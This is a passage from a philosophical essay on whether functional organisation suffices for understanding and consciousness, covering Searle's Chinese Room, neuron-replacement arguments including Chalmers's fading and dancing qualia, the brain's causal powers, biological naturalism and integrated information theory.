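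The original Chinese Room argument also needs a link between understanding and consciousness, because the man's denial that he understands Chinese is decisive only if he would be aware of any understanding he had. Larry Hauser argued in 2002 that Searle is too quick to infer that he understands nothing from the fact that he seems to himself to understand nothing. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man's situation is not normal. Without the link, he might understand the Chinese word for "hamburger" unconsciously. This is hard to believe of someone who could not pick out a hamburger when he heard the word, but that reason for doubt concerns what he can do rather than how he feels.

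### Dennett on original intentionality

Dennett denies that any thoughts have original intentionality. According to the Encyclopedia, he treats all attributions of intentionality, even to ourselves, as tools for predicting behaviour. We say that a customer wants a hamburger because it helps us predict that he will go to the counter. If saying the same of a robot predicts its behaviour equally well, then the robot wants a hamburger in the only sense that anything does. On this view understanding depends on an observer, so the argument from relational roles fails for a more basic reason.

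One objection is that whoever makes the prediction must already have thoughts about customers and hamburgers. If those thoughts are also only useful attributions, somebody has to make those attributions, and so on without end. Dennett has replied elsewhere that human intentionality derives from natural selection, which designed us without having any thoughts. That stops the regress, but it means our intentionality comes from a causal process and not from an interpreter, which brings him close to Dretske. A functionalist doesn't have to go as far as Dennett, and needs only the claim that original intentionality can be relational, as it is on the causal and two-factor theories.

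Dennett also accuses Searle of confusing the claim that we can't derive semantics from syntax with the claim that we can't derive the *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. Searle did distinguish the two in his 1980 paper, where he says that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", the symbols mean nothing to it, not just that it lacks second-order information about what they mean. It is harder to see how the room supports the first claim, because the man can report only on what he is aware of. A symbol could refer to hamburgers because of its causes and effects without the man being aware of it, and his report would be the same.

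### What follows from the link

Whether understanding requires consciousness affects how much of the wider debate is relevant here. Mary's first sight of red and Chalmers's argument about structure and dynamics concern conscious experience, as does much of the doubt about Block's nation of China. To apply such results to understanding, one needs an argument like this:

1. Some possible system has organisation O and is not conscious.
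2. Nothing understands unless it is conscious.
3. So some possible system has organisation O and does not understand.

The argument is valid, but step 1 has no implications for understanding without step 2. Searle requires only that a state *could* become conscious, so he would need a system whose states could not become conscious at all, and step 1 does not provide one.

Even if understanding required consciousness, and some functional organisation guaranteed consciousness, it would not follow that the organisation guaranteed understanding. A newborn baby, for example, is presumably conscious but has no idea what a hamburger is.

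## Replacing neurons while keeping the organisation

Few people would credit the gymnasium or the nation of China with a mind. In a 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started instead with his readers, who certainly have minds. He asked them to imagine chips gradually replacing their brain cells, each chip giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces. The readers would probably go on talking exactly as they do now. But if Searle is right, Pylyshyn argued, they would eventually stop meaning anything by what they said. He wrote that your words would become for you just "certain noises that circuits caused you to make" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

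Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and meant it as an objection. Critics of functionalism can ask why anyone should expect understanding to appear in the gymnasium, but in cases like Pylyshyn's it is present from the start, so these critics have to explain when and why it would disappear.

### A demon and a radio link

In another commentary, John Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons stay in place but have a thin coating that stops them from making each other fire. A demon, which he named after Searle, stimulates each neuron just when the others would have. The speaker should still understand Chinese, although her neurons have lost the power to affect one another and the demon that now has it understands only English.

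Searle agrees that she would still understand. His only objection is that her neurons keep the right causal powers and just need some help. He says that if someone had to massage his head to wake him in the morning, that wouldn't show that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness. He adds that a demon who intervenes at a low enough level reproduces the causes of understanding rather than describing them, and so reproduces understanding too.

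Searle accepts that there is understanding in the demon's case, even though the demon works every junction and knows no more Chinese than the man with the valves. This concession means that an ignorant operator is not enough to prevent understanding. Yet Searle thought it obvious that when the man worked every junction in a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain, the result understood nothing. He must therefore be relying on the difference between pipes and neurons.

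David Cole's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also replaces the neurons. A man called Otto has a disease that disables one of his neurons. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, which the man in the Chinese Room controls by radio, though neither he nor Otto knows this. When Otto's other neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in the room. The man then follows his program to operate valves and switches, which make the artificial neuron release the chemicals the natural one would have released. As the disease spreads, the man takes over more and more neurons. Cole asks whether Otto will notice and, if so, when and why.

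Hardly anyone would say that Otto stops understanding English when he loses one neuron. Searle could again reply that the rest of the brain has the right powers and only needs help. But this reply weakens as the number of natural neurons falls, and once the man controls all of them, there is nothing left to help. Otto is then much like the robot with Searle inside it, which Searle said understood nothing, so Searle would have to hold that Otto's understanding disappeared at some point during the replacement.

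No real man could work the switches fast enough, since neurons affect each other within thousandths of a second. Otto's case is therefore not direct evidence of what the laws of nature permit. Chips might be fast enough, and the later discussion focuses on them.

### Searle's three outcomes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle himself imagines that his brain is deteriorating and that doctors gradually replace it with silicon chips. He describes three possible outcomes.

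| Mental life | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| stays the same | stays the same |
| shrinks to nothing | stays the same |
| stays the same | stops, until the patient is completely paralysed |

Searle leaves open whether a machine made of silicon could think, so he does not claim to know which of the three outcomes would happen. He uses them to argue that mind and behaviour can each exist without the other.

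The case in which the patient ends up paralysed is irrelevant to functional organisation, because chips that leave him paralysed have not copied what his neurons did. The important case is the one in which his mental life shrinks while his behaviour continues, which Searle describes from the patient's point of view. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, beyond his control, "I see a red object in front of me."

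### Fading experience

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that this would not happen if the chips preserved the patient's organisation. ("Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defends a principle of organisational invariance, according to which anything with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality.

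To specify an organisation in his sense, one says how many components there are, which states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the present states of all of them and on the inputs. If there are n components, the rule for component i has the form

new sᵢ = fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, inputs),

with further rules for the outputs. The three-unit network's rule "new B = old A" is a very simple example. Two systems have the same organisation if their parts follow the same rules, whatever the parts are. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states, because otherwise a sleeping twin would share his organisation but not his experiences.

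His first argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organisation as a conscious person has no experience.
2. A series of systems connects the person with the silicon system. Each differs from the one before only by a small replacement, and all have the same organisation.
3. Along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
4. It is very implausible that it disappears suddenly.
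5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. This is also very implausible.
7. So the silicon system probably has experience after all.

The series begins by replacing one neuron with a chip that has tiny converters, which turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron as well, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, only the chips at its edge still use chemical signals, and by the end none do. If other cells, such as the glial cells that surround neurons, also affect what happens, chips replace those too.

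If experience disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. Any point at which this happened would be arbitrary. Removing one stone can make an arch fall because that stone was holding up others, but the chip does everything the neuron did. Chalmers admits that small causes can have large effects in physics. But he says that in all the fundamental laws we know of, one quantity depends continuously on another, so there are always intermediate cases. Here, they would be stages of faded experience.

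Chalmers argues against fading by describing Joe, who is halfway along the series and is watching a basketball game. A spectator with an ordinary brain would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear the crowd roar and have a throbbing headache. Joe sees a faint pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But he has the same organisation as the ordinary spectator, so he praises the vivid colours, complains about the noise and says his head is killing him. If a judgement is a state with a certain functional role, he also makes the same judgements as the ordinary spectator.

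People's experience fades when they fall asleep, but they also stop noticing things and no longer claim to be wide awake. Joe can still distinguish every shade of red in a test. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but something has gone wrong with the way they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience has not faded.

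Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that he is going blind. Chalmers replies that no part of the patient's brain could contain this knowledge. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would if he could see, so they cannot be producing new amazement and despair, and Searle surely does not think that the chips are producing them. This reply seems strong. It leaves Searle with a patient who goes blind without ever suspecting it, which is stranger than his original story.

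### Why should Joe be right?

The argument depends on step 6, that a rational, conscious being could not be so wrong about its own experience. Joe's reports do not support this step, because the organisation determines what he says, and he would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded. A critic who does not believe the fully silicon system when it says it is conscious has no obvious reason to believe Joe.

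Chalmers relies instead on a generalisation. In every familiar case, he says, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention can judge their experience fairly accurately. This is plausible, but every familiar case is a being whose brain consists entirely of living cells. If experience depends on the material, replacing half the cells could change a being's experience without changing its judgements about that experience. Chalmers can answer that every generalisation goes beyond the cases it is based on, and that we need a reason to expect an exception here. So the argument makes it harder to hold that the material matters, but someone who already has a reason to hold this has a reason to doubt step 6. Chalmers offers the argument as a case from plausibility, not as a proof.

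A recent objection concerns the choice in step 3. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a certain holistic structure. A critic could then argue that if experience depends on a large pattern of activity as a whole, replacing parts of the pattern need not make the colours paler. Instead, it might become less and less clear whether there is any experience, just as it becomes unclear whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. There might then be no stage at which Joe definitely has experiences and is definitely wrong about them.

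Chalmers says his argument is not the fallacy about heaps, because he allows for a continuum and objects to what the intermediate cases would be like. He is right, but he describes those cases as fainter but still definite experiences. If it can be indefinite whether someone is conscious, there is another kind of intermediate case, which his description of Joe does not cover. It is hard to imagine what an indefinite case of being in pain would be, but it may be no harder than imagining the exact moment in evolution when the first conscious animal appeared.

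### Switching between two circuits

Fading does not rule out that the silicon system has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original person saw red. A system halfway between them might see purple and be right about every distinction it drew. Chalmers's second argument is meant to exclude this too:

1. Suppose that a person and a silicon system with the same organisation both look at a red apple, and that the person has a red experience and the silicon system a blue one.
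2. Take the stages at which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Somewhere, two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, because ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue.
3. At the earlier of these two stages, surgeons install the chips that would take the subject to the later one, as a spare circuit beside the neurons. A switch determines which of the two circuits is connected to the rest of the brain.
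4. When someone flips the switch, the subject's experience changes. Her organisation is the same as it would have been otherwise, so she notices nothing.
5. It is extremely implausible that an attentive, rational person would fail to notice such a change.
6. So the two systems do not differ in this way.

If someone flipped the switch repeatedly, the colours she experienced would change back and forth while she calmly described a red apple. The argument also works if the silicon system has no experience, because at some stage of the replacement, flipping a switch would make her experience go from vivid to dull and back.

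This version is in one respect harder to reject than Joe's case, because the change is sudden and happens to one person, who is looking straight at the apple. Chalmers adds that if such things could happen, they might be happening to us now, since the molecules in our brains change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job. A critic could reply that this turnover preserves the brain's general chemistry, while replacing neurons with silicon would not. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line at a change in chemistry, but someone who believes that the chemistry is responsible for experience would have such a reason.

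Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse Chalmers of using an expression in two senses. Whether or not they are right, a change in experience is different from an experience of change. To notice that the apple has turned from red to blue, the subject must compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. If her memory of the earlier colour also depends on the circuit behind the switch, the remembered red may turn blue too, and she will find no difference. That would explain why she notices nothing, without any failure of attention or reasoning. But it would also mean that a person's memory of her own experience a second ago could be completely wrong, so the consequence is not much easier to accept.

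Chalmers imagines that somebody might actually carry out this experiment on him. He knows in advance that he would report a constant red, and he thinks the evidence would then be hard to dispute. This seems wrong, for the same reason that Joe's reports prove nothing. Let I be the hypothesis that experience depends only on organisation, M the hypothesis that it also depends on material, and R the report that nothing changed. If the switch preserves the organisation, then

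P(R | I) = P(R | M) = 1.

If the subject is certain to give the same report whether or not experience survives the replacement, the report cannot favour either hypothesis. The experiment could show that the chips preserve the organisation, since the subject might well cry out if they didn't. Any conclusion about experience depends on the argument rather than the report.

Chalmers also lists some loopholes in the argument. It does not exclude very small differences in experience, such as those between neighbouring shades of dark red, or differences at the unattended edge of the visual field. The replaced part must not be too large, since replacing half a brain at once might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare. Circuits also cannot be swapped between systems that run at very different speeds unless one is first sped up or the other slowed down.

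### Laws of nature and what a thing consists in

If Chalmers is right, organisation is sufficient for experience under the laws of nature, just as heating an iron bar is sufficient to lengthen it. But we can at least describe a world with other laws in which hot iron shrinks.

Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It can be accepted by someone who thinks that experience is a further ingredient of the world, which the laws of nature add wherever the right organisation occurs. Chalmers does not claim that organisation is constitutively sufficient for experience, as the arrangement of the stones is for an arch, and he gives two reasons why his arguments cannot establish this. First, fading and dancing experiences are very implausible, but we seem able to make sense of them, as we can of a world where the theory of relativity is false. Second, even if they made no sense, the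 arguments would start from a fact we know only from experience, that people with brains like ours are conscious. They would therefore show that if one system with a certain organisation is conscious, so is every other system with that organisation, but not that having the organisation is all there is to being conscious.

If an argument like Chalmers's succeeded for understanding, the lawful reading of the organisation claim would be false, because the laws of nature would ensure that at least one organisation, a human speaker's, never occurred without understanding. A replacement argument need not explain what understanding is to refute the lawful reading. The constitutive reading would remain an open question.

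### When would "hamburger" lose its meaning?

Chalmers's arguments are about experience, so they need some changes to apply to understanding. Suppose that surgeons replace, in stages, the brain of a woman who has eaten and talked about hamburgers for years. At every stage she orders hamburgers, sends back burned ones, tells them apart from fishcakes and can explain what they are. If the final system means nothing by "hamburger", her understanding must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually.

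A sudden loss of understanding is no more plausible than a sudden loss of experience. One more chip would turn her order from a request for food into an empty noise, although she would still say it at the same moment, for the same apparent reasons, and eat what the waiter brought. Gradual loss sounds more natural because understanding comes in degrees, but it is unclear how she could half-understand the word while every inference and every use of it stayed intact. A child who has just learned the word understands it less well than a cook does, but the child makes mistakes with it that the woman does not.

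In one respect, it is easier to believe that the woman could lose her understanding without noticing than that she could lose her experience without noticing. People are often mistaken about whether they understand a word, like a German who thinks that "hamburger" on a menu means a person from Hamburg. So a premise that rational people generally know what they understand would be less secure than Chalmers's premise about experience. However, such mistakes usually come out. The German will discover his when the food arrives, whereas the woman never encounters a surprise that could reveal hers.

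A more serious difficulty concerns her judgements. Chalmers takes judgements to be functional states, so he says that Joe judges his experience to be vivid. But if the organisation claim is true, a state with the functional role of a judgement need not have any content. A critic can then deny that the final system judges anything when it produces the sentence "I know what 'hamburger' means", so there is no false judgement to explain. If we insist that the same organisation guarantees the same judgements, we have assumed that organisation is sufficient for content, which was supposed to be the conclusion. The reply to Searle's terrified patient has a similar weakness if we use it here, because it assumes that beliefs could not change while everything in the brain went on as before.

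The functionalist can avoid part of this difficulty by replacing only a small part of the patient's brain. Suppose, for simplicity, that her grasp of "hamburger" depends on neurons that her grasp of other words does not, and that the surgeons replace only those neurons. Critics who believe in the powers of neurons should then accept that she still has real thoughts about words, meanings and herself. One of these thoughts, that she understands "hamburger", is now false. Like Joe, she is a rational thinker who is wrong about something that should be obvious to her.

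Now suppose the replacement is made by a switch, which someone flips while she is saying "I'd like a hamburger with onions", between "a" and "hamburger". She intended to order a hamburger before the flip. On the critic's view, she has no thought about hamburgers after it, yet she finishes the sentence, waits for her food and is annoyed when it is late. The critic has to say that her intention vanished mid-sentence and that everything it would have caused happened anyway, which is harder to believe than that she still means hamburgers.

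The example is simplified, because a word's meaning may not depend on its own separate group of neurons. If her grasp of "hamburger" depends on her grasp of "meat", "eat" and "order", nobody could remove it without affecting the others. The critic might then say, similar to Mogensen's objection, that all her understanding becomes indefinite at once. But the critic must then accept that her thoughts could become empty while her reasoning remained faultless.

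The argument is also limited because surgery preserves history. On Dretske's theory, the double from the swamp lacks understanding because its states did not acquire their functions through learning. A chip that surgeons install because it does what a learned neural circuit did may inherit the circuit's function, as a new carburettor takes over the function of the old one. Dretske could therefore accept that the woman still means hamburgers, but deny that a silicon system with the same organisation would if someone had assembled it by accident last week. Chalmers acknowledges such a loophole for dancing experience, but thinks it implausible that remote history should affect present experience except through its traces in the brain. The loophole is more serious for understanding, because some theories of content make history essential.

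### How much the chips must copy

Perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. A neuron may respond to its chemical surroundings in ways that silicon cannot reproduce, or its behaviour may be impossible to compute. Chalmers replies that the silicon system would then have a different organisation, so it would not be an exception to his principle. Mogensen likewise points out that the principle is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glial cells and similar materials to realise the organisation that consciousness requires.

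This objection threatens the prospect of silicon minds more than it threatens functionalism, and it does not help the organisation claim on its lawful reading. If only living neurons could have a human speaker's organisation, the laws of nature would rule out a system that had the organisation without neurons, so no such system could be a case of organisation without understanding. But if the organisation and the material always occurred together, nobody could separate them to find out which was responsible for understanding, and "organisation is enough" would make no predictions that "neurons are necessary" did not.

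The grain of the organisation also matters. Replacement arguments support invariance at the level of neurons, or at whatever level determines all of a person's dispositions. They give no reason to think that a program like Schank's understands anything, because nobody could turn a human brain into such a program by replacing parts one at a time while keeping the organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Clark defended a position of this sort, microfunctionalism, in 1991. He accepted that a system might match our coarse organisation and still lack experience, but denied that this refutes functionalism at the level of neural networks.

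Chalmers nevertheless thinks the series can extend to the Chinese Room. Tiny people first replace the neurons one by one. Each person then takes over more neurons, keeping written records of their states, until one person does everything. He says that if the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation, the system has experiences that the person maintaining it does not share.

When one little person takes over from two, the state of one neuron no longer acts directly on the next. Instead, the person reads one record and changes another. This departs from the original organisation in the same way as a clerk working out the states of the three-unit network on paper. A functionalist who thinks it matters which parts act on which, and by what route, can therefore accept the cases where chips replace neurons but reject those where one person does the work of several. The program claim could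 then be true while the organisation claim, on its lawful reading, is false.

### Replacing a stomach

Someone might object that replacement arguments prove too much, since one could apply them to digestion. Suppose surgeons replaced the cells of a stomach with devices that only exchanged the right signals with each other and with the nerves. The devices would preserve the organisation of signals, but they would not digest food, so the patient would starve.

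We can explain when digestion would be lost, because each cell's replacement would leave a little less acid and fewer enzymes. Pylyshyn made a related point about milk, another of Searle's comparisons. Lactation produces a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle also regarded intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes. Searle denied this and said that intentionality consists of states, processes and events, which the structure of the brain both causes and realises.

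However, the surgeons copied only part of the stomach's organisation, because their devices did not break down the food. If understanding is similar, a critic should be able to name an effect of neurons that the chips would leave out. If that effect changes what the other neurons do, a chip without it has not preserved the organisation, so the case is not a counterexample. If it doesn't change what they do, a speaker could gain or lose understanding without any change in what she says, writes or does.

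## The brain's causal powers

If no functional organisation is enough for understanding, something else must explain why a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. Searle proposes the brain's causal powers. He thinks biochemistry enables brains to produce minds, much as it enables stomachs to digest food. He also thinks a system without an equivalent ability would understand nothing, however well it answered questions.

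### An engine with enough power

In his 1990 article, Searle adds a fourth axiom to the three about programs, minds and syntax, and draws three further conclusions:

Axiom 4. Brains cause minds.

Conclusion 2. Any other system that could cause minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.

Conclusion 3 is that any artificial brain that produced mental phenomena would have to duplicate the specific causal powers of brains, which it couldn't do just by running a program.

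Conclusion 4. Human brains do not produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

Searle illustrates the axiom with thirst. At least some kinds of thirst occur when particular neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and a peptide called angiotensin II makes them fire. He says that, as far as anyone knows, every mental event, even a thought about a mathematical theorem, has specific causes of this sort.

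Searle explains Conclusion 2 with an analogy. To drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric engine needs at least as much power, but it doesn't have to work the same way. Similarly, another thinking system could be made of silicon or even beer cans, provided it had the relevant powers.

Searle says that Conclusion 2 follows trivially, but it does so only if it refers to just those powers of the brain that matter for producing a mind. A bicycle can deliver a letter without having all the powers of a lorry, and another system might likewise produce a mind without having all the powers of a brain. Conclusion 2 does not identify which powers matter.

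The analogy also suits functionalists better than it suits Searle. An engine's power output is

P = τω,

where τ is the torque on its shaft and ω is the speed at which the shaft turns. The formula applies equally to petrol and electric engines, because it concerns what an engine does to the shaft and not what the engine consists of. If the brain's powers are like this, a functionalist can accept Conclusion 2 and add that a suitable organisation is what provides them. Searle may have meant the analogy only to show that different mechanisms can have equal powers. In that case, it leaves open what kind of powers they are.

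Searle's conclusions 3 and 4 are about programs. To extend them to every functional organisation, he would need to add that no functional organisation could supply the brain's causal powers either, and he doesn't argue for this in the 1990 article.

### What would the powers do?

Anyone who does add it faces a dilemma:

1. If organisation is never enough, brains understand partly because of some further powers.
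2. Either these powers are dispositions to affect the brain's other states or its outputs, or they are not.
3. If they are, they are functional roles at a finer grain. An organisation described at that grain includes them, so the organisation claim fails there.
4. If they are not, they make no difference to what anyone does. Nobody could detect them from outside, and natural selection could not have favoured them.

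Dennett pressed the second half of this dilemma in 1987. He quotes Searle as distinguishing the brain's powers to produce mental states from its powers to produce "input-output relations", and as saying that a robot could have all the input-output powers and still be "a total zombie". Dennett objects that the powers to produce mental states would then have "no telltale effect on behavior", where he counts as behaviour anything that observers could in principle detect, including what happens inside a cell. He asks how Searle knows that all human brains have these powers, since left-handers' brains might only mimic the brains of people who understand.

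Searle has a reasonable answer about left-handers. Each of us knows from our own case that one human brain produces understanding, and similar causes usually have similar effects. This answer doesn't help with Martians or silicon. Searle says it is an empirical question whether they have minds, but if their behaviour and internal workings don't count as evidence, it is unclear what would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of why understanding evolved. Natural selection favours organisms for what they do, so if a system of pipes could do everything an understanding creature does, understanding seems to give the creature no advantage.

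One response is that understanding could be a by-product. Frank Jackson gave an example of a by-product in 1982, in the article that introduced Mary. A polar bear's coat is heavy, which is a disadvantage, but selection favoured thick coats because they are warm, and thick coats are heavy. Similarly, selection might have favoured brains for controlling behaviour, and brain tissue might produce understanding as well. This explains how understanding could have evolved without being useful. But it also implies that a woman who reads a menu and orders a hamburger doesn't order it because she understood the menu. Some philosophers accept a similar consequence about the way experiences feel, but it is much harder to accept about understanding, which seems to be what enables her to order.

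A better response uses Searle's comparison with engines. Burning petrol makes a petrol car move, even though an electric car can go just as fast without burning anything. Similarly, understanding could cause our behaviour even if a system without understanding could do everything we do. Natural selection could then have favoured understanding, because selection acts only on the variants that arise. Our ancestors competed with animals that dealt less well with their surroundings, not with systems of pipes that behaved exactly as they did.

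This answer to the objection from evolution seems sound to me, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the special powers do nothing. Burning petrol pushes pistons, heats the cylinder and produces exhaust, and an electric motor does none of this. If understanding is like burning petrol, it has particular effects inside the brain, even if a different mechanism could produce the same speech. Those effects belong to a finer-grained organisation, which is the first half of the dilemma.

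A defender of Searle can reply that causal powers belong to materials, not to patterns. A glass vase is fragile if it would break when struck. Fragility is a role, and the bonds in the glass fill it. The bonds explain why the vase breaks, whereas to call it fragile is only to say that something in it would make it break. Similarly, a more detailed description of a brain's organisation would cover more of what its parts do, but it would never include the biochemistry that enables them to do it.

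The defender of the brain's causal powers is right that realisers are needed to explain how roles produce their effects. But a clay pot is fragile too, so it does not follow that the material matters to whether something is fragile. To show that it matters to understanding, the defender would have to say that two materials could have all the same dispositions to affect other states, yet only one produce understanding. If the understanding then affects what the brain does, the materials differ in their dispositions after all. If it doesn't, it is a by-product. Defining the power simply as the power to produce understanding also explains nothing, like the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

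The dilemma does not refute every version of the organisation claim. Someone could accept that a fine-grained enough organisation always produces understanding by natural law, but deny that understanding consists in having that organisation. Someone who accepts that understanding is a by-product that has no effects can also deny that the organisation is enough to produce it by natural law. But they can't then use the practical benefits of understanding as evidence that brains have a special power.

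### Smaller units

Functionalists who accept the first half of the dilemma must still say how fine-grained the relevant organisation is. In Clark's microfunctionalism, it is made up of small units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, and that brains think because of their physical properties. He thought the relevant property was that brains have "variable and flexible substructures", which programs like Schank's lack and which a functional description at the level of neural networks can capture.

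Clark drew on William Lycan's reply to Block, which likewise called for smaller units. In his 1987 book *Consciousness*, Lycan also argued that no single boundary separates roles from realisers. A neuron realises a role in a network, but it is a neuron because of the tasks it performs. Its membranes and molecules carry out those tasks and have tasks of their own.

If Lycan is right, it is hard to state the view that the brain's material matters rather than its organisation, because a psychologist can treat a neuron as material while a biochemist treats it as an organisation of molecules. Searle could move to the molecular level and say that carbon or sodium is essential. But his example of thirst seems to concern what angiotensin II does to neurons, and he gives no reason to think that a different molecule with all the same effects would not cause thirst.

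In "Troubles with Functionalism", Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to creatures that have them, and liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them. Larger units make functionalism more liberal, as his nation of China example shows, while smaller units make it more chauvinist, because an intelligent Martian might have nothing that works like a neuron. A functionalist can avoid denying that Martians understand by claiming only that our fine-grained organisation is sufficient for understanding, not that it is necessary, and this weaker claim is still enough to contradict the organisation claim.

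Critics have more often accused Searle of chauvinism. Richard Sharvy's 1983 reply was titled "It Ain't the Meat, it's the Motion", and J. Maloney defended Searle in "The Right Stuff" in 1987. Steven Pinker retold a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because human heads are full of meat. The charge is unfair if it means that Searle thinks only biological brains could understand, since he leaves open whether other things could. A fairer complaint is that he gives no way to find out whether the aliens, or their machines, have the right causal powers.

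Margaret Boden thought that neuroscience already favoured functionalists. She argued in 1988 that, insofar as we understand how the brain supports the mind, biochemistry matters to psychology only through "the information-bearing functions grounded in it". This is some evidence that organisation is important, but psychologists look for functions, so we would expect them to find some. The Encyclopedia mentions research on anaesthesia suggesting that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between brain regions breaks down. But anaesthetics work by changing the brain's chemistry, and its organisation changes too, so these cases don't show which of the two consciousness depends on.

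### Storms and artificial hearts

Searle thinks functionalists overlook the difference between simulating something and duplicating it. Nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that model water molecules, because a model includes only some features of what it represents. He adds that he could easily program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy", but the computer would not love anyone.

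The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with artificial hearts and limbs. A person with an artificial leg really walks, and an artificial heart seems to be a heart made of different materials, not a simulation of one. But a computer model of a heart is different again:

| | Does it pump blood? | What it has in common with the patient's own heart |
|---|---|---|
| A computer model of the heart | no | its numbers change in step with the heart's pressures and volumes |
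| An artificial heart | yes | its role in the body |
| A heart grown from the patient's cells | yes | its role and its material |

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, draw distinctions that fit these three cases. A system externally simulates another if an observer interprets its states as representing the other's states. It realises the other's organisation if its own causes and effects give it that organisation. It duplicates the other if it also has the same relevant physical constitution. Kanai and Ma argue that a conscious machine would need to realise the right organisation but wouldn't need to duplicate a brain. They add that one system can both simulate and realise another, so calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

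Understanding seems more like pumping than like getting wet. Getting wet requires a particular kind of material, a liquid. We explain the heart's pumping by what happens to the blood, not by what the heart is made of. Similarly, the leading theories of understanding the word "hamburger" mention inferences and causal connections but no material.

The comparison with an artificial heart is not conclusive. A surgeon can check that an artificial heart works by measuring blood flow, but there is no agreed measure of understanding apart from performance, and Searle denies that performance is enough. The comparison also doesn't support the idea that running a program is sufficient for understanding. An artificial heart works because it is connected to arteries and pushes real blood through them. If understanding is similar, an artificial speaker might need the right connections among its own parts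 and with the world, which running a program would not guarantee. Copeland's point about simulation also applies, because a model heart's inability to pump would not show that hearts can't pump.

### Life and meat

Recent defenders of a biological view say more than Searle did about which causal powers matter, though they write mainly about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. "Biological naturalism" was also Searle's name for his position. Kanai and Ma list biological features that such a view might treat as essential: neurons and the surrounding glial cells, membranes, neurotransmitters, metabolism, and the way an organism maintains itself. Gardels (2026) presents a later essay by Seth under the stronger title *Only What Is Alive Can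 Be Conscious*.

Most of these features are processes. If these processes are what matters, Seth, like Bishop and Nasuto in *From Maps to Metabolism*, has described an organisation that ordinary computers lack, not an additional ingredient. This reading fits Seth's view that artificial consciousness would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. In their hierarchy of functional levels, Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, treat the need for a particular substrate as a limit on what can realise a given level of organisation, rather than as a further level. On that approach, a functionalist can hold that only living tissue is suitable for a conscious mind.

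Ned Block argues in his 2025 article "Can only meat machines be conscious?" that computational functionalists move too quickly from the claim that a system carries out the right computations to the claim that it is conscious. The biological mechanisms that realise the computations might also be necessary. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel groups Block with Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith among thinkers who emphasise biology. But Block distinguishes between a role and the mechanism that realises it, not between living and lifeless things, so one could accept his view without thinking that metabolism is essential.

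Block uses fragility to explain the distinction. A glass and a dry biscuit both break when hit with a hammer. To explain why one leaves shards and the other crumbs, we have to look at what they are made of. A functionalist could reply that a tendency to leave shards is another disposition, and that we notice the difference in material because of it. Similarly, if neurons produce consciousness and chips carrying out the same computations do not, this may be because neurons also do things that the computational description leaves out.

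Block can accept this and keep his objection, because he is criticising *computational* functionalism. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him for the podcast Mindscape in January 2026, says in his introduction that Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than the functional aspects of inputs and outputs. That view is also compatible with consciousness consisting in some richer organisation. So Block's recent argument supports a version of the program claim about consciousness, but doesn't by itself support the organisation claim.

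Dennett described how functionalism could be true even if only organic brains could think. Neurons might process information with the molecules inside them, such as enzymes, and a chip that had to simulate thousands of these molecules might be too slow to guide a body through the world. He admitted this was speculative, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that the molecules' signals would spread too slowly to be useful. But if it were true, biology would matter for a reason anyone could discover. Dennett said he would bet a considerable sum that anything with the quick wits of the robot C-3PO was controlled by an organic brain.

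### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi began to develop in 2004, seems at first to be directly opposed to functionalism. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. The measure of this is how much cause-effect power the system would lose if it were divided at its weakest point. In the three-unit network, A affects B, B affects C, and B and C both affect A, so any division interrupts influences in both directions. If B and C did not affect A, separating A from them would not change what happens to A. According to the theory, the three units would then not form a conscious whole, even a minimal one.

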